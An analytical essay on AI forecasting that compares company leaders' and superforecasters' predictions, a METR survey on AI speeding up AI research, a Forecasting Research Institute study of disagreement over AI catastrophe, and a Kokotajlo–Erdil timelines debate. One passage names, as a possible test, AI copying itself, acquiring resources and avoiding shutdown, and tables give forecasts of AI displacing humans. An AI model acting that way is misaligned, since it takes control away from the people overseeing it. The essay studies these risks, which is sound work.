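Todd had this difficulty with his own writing. An article he published in March 2025 gave several figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He says these weren't formal forecasts, and judges that "about three were on track and three or four were too slow". His LEAP forecasts came with numbers and ranges, so he could grade them exactly. Three results fell within his range and two beat it.

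The six-to-18-month rule is also generous, because it counts a leader as roughly right even if a development takes three times as long as the leader said. With the same allowance in the other direction, a superforecaster who predicted that a development would take three years would be roughly right if it took one. The superforecasters' revenue forecast would probably pass that test. The LEAP experts' forecast of 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 would still fail badly, because it came true within weeks.

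Leaders also make far more predictions than people remember, and the remembered ones may be unusually good or bad. A fairer method would be to collect every dated claim from a fixed period and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes write criteria for each. Superforecasters could then answer the same questions about future claims. Until somebody does this, Todd's ranking is decent evidence that company leaders expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and that the leaders' forecasts were often closer to what happened, but it can't show by how many months.

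The rule doesn't help in judging the leaders' dates for AGI either. Unlike claims about 2030, claims about the next six months are usually extrapolations from a product that already exists inside the company.

### Faster research and its effects

The insiders' main argument for short timelines is that AI will speed up AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to test whether superforecasters accept this argument, and METR published the results in August 2025. The experts had either done technical research in machine learning or forecast AI progress, and were closer to AI-focused forecasters than to lab insiders. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done some research.

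The survey defined progress in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

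If effective compute grew by a factor of g a year over those six years, matching that growth in two years would require a total factor of g⁶, or g³ a year. If g were 10, a value invented for illustration, growth would have to rise from tenfold to a thousandfold a year. METR calls this a threefold acceleration because three years of progress would happen in one.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
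|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The hypothetical about month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters, which suggests that they accept much of the insiders' argument but doubt that AI will be good enough at research soon. Their answers even put a rough ceiling on how likely they thought it. The overall chance of acceleration must be at least the chance that AI passes the test multiplied by the chance of acceleration if it does, so

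P(AI passes) ≤ 8 / 18 ≈ 44 percent

The same calculation for the experts gives a ceiling of 98 percent, which hardly restricts them. Oddly, their estimate barely rose. They may have been almost certain that AI would pass, or thought that passing would make little difference. It is impossible to tell from the medians of groups of eight and ten, and METR warns that some of the results are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

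The groups' forecasts also converged under only some of the hypotheticals. When participants assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

#### The definition inside the definition

METR worked hard to make this question precise, but it still left a good deal to judgment. Measuring effective compute requires deciding when two very different models perform equally well, and no single benchmark covers the whole range. The survey left that decision to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would compare the models' economic value. METR also found signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

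This matters most for the last row of the table. The extreme events included global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. But the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it had. So the two groups were imagining partly different worlds, even though the word "AGI" wasn't in the hypothetical.

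That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would cause such events. They expected technical and physical barriers, and they expected people to intervene. A disagreement this large, at least a factor of 36 on each event, probably comes mostly from different views of how the world would respond to powerful AI.

### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about catastrophe

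An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result with more time and discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and had them spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why. In the 2022 tournament, the 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

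The resulting gap is much wider than the gap between typical superforecasters and typical experts. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. In the 2023 project, existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for a million years.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
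|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both sides took powerful AI to mean AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and they gave it almost the same chance of arriving this century. If a catastrophe would require powerful AI, dividing the fourth row by the first gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, which is about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. Their forecasts of whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 explain almost none of that difference.

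But groups that agree about 2100 can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Two people could both be 90 percent sure of arrival by 2100, one with a median of 2035 and the other with a median of 2070. The second row suggests that the groups did disagree about the timing of a later and more extreme milestone. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The skeptics' date was 405 years later than the other group's.

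The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long wait that skeptics expect between powerful AI and that milestone as a question for future research. Some skeptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that even very capable AI would leave a "long tail" of tasks that require people. An AGI definition with a threshold of 95 percent of domains leaves out most of that tail, while one that covers every occupation includes it. A skeptic could therefore consistently give an early date for the first definition and a very late date for the second.

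Questions about the next few years explained little of the dispute over catastrophe. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, would narrow the gap less.

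The two sides appear to nearly agree in the last row of the table, and Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that they disagree less over longer periods. However, the question in that row both extends the deadline by centuries and counts milder outcomes than extinction, such as the population falling by half or people becoming very unhappy. A question about extinction alone over 1,000 years would show how much of the convergence came from timing.

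The skeptics also tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. This fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters expected less change in both AI and climate technology than the experts did. The concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this is unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

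### "2027" against "2040"

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed timelines with Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil, the lab insider of the two, had the longer timelines. He used to work at Epoch AI and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, sums up Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views in two ways. In the first, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, an apparent gap of 13 years. In the second, both estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. According to Patel, the two agreed that this was not a huge difference.

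The first comparison is between different targets, since full automation presumably requires robots and superintelligence doesn't. But Erdil's two numbers also show how a moderate difference in probability can become a large difference in years. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation with it, his probability of full automation rises from about 20 percent at the end of 2028 to 50 percent in 2040, or by less than three percentage points a year. Someone who is 30 points more confident than Erdil about the end of 2028 therefore has a median more than a decade earlier than his.

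The transcript makes it less clear that the forecasts are about the same event. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent probability to a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. By this he means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI by using a fixed pool of computing power and data ever more efficiently, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Three years from the recording is November 2029, almost a year after Patel's deadline, so Erdil's figure for the period before 2029 could be well below 20 percent. But AI could also surpass every human expert through more chips and data, without a software-only loop, and that possibility would raise his figure for Patel's event.

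Kokotajlo opened in the transcript by saying that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", unless something substantially slows the companies down, and that progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot. This is also a more careful claim than "superintelligence next year". If these chances were 55 and 80 percent, for example, the chance of both would be 44 percent, so superintelligence in 2027 would be slightly less likely than not, even if it followed immediately. His figure of over 50 percent before 2029 is easier to reach because it allows another year for the automation.

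Both men have shortened their timelines. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In an interview about two years after ChatGPT's release, Patel asked Erdil why full automation of remote work would take another 30 years. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is about 15 years earlier than a 30-year wait would have put it, and the target is no easier.

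Their remaining disagreement is mainly about the feedback loop. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would probably agree, so a benchmark for either skill couldn't settle their argument. A better test would measure how much faster research becomes at a company whose computing power stays the same, but the leading companies keep buying more chips.
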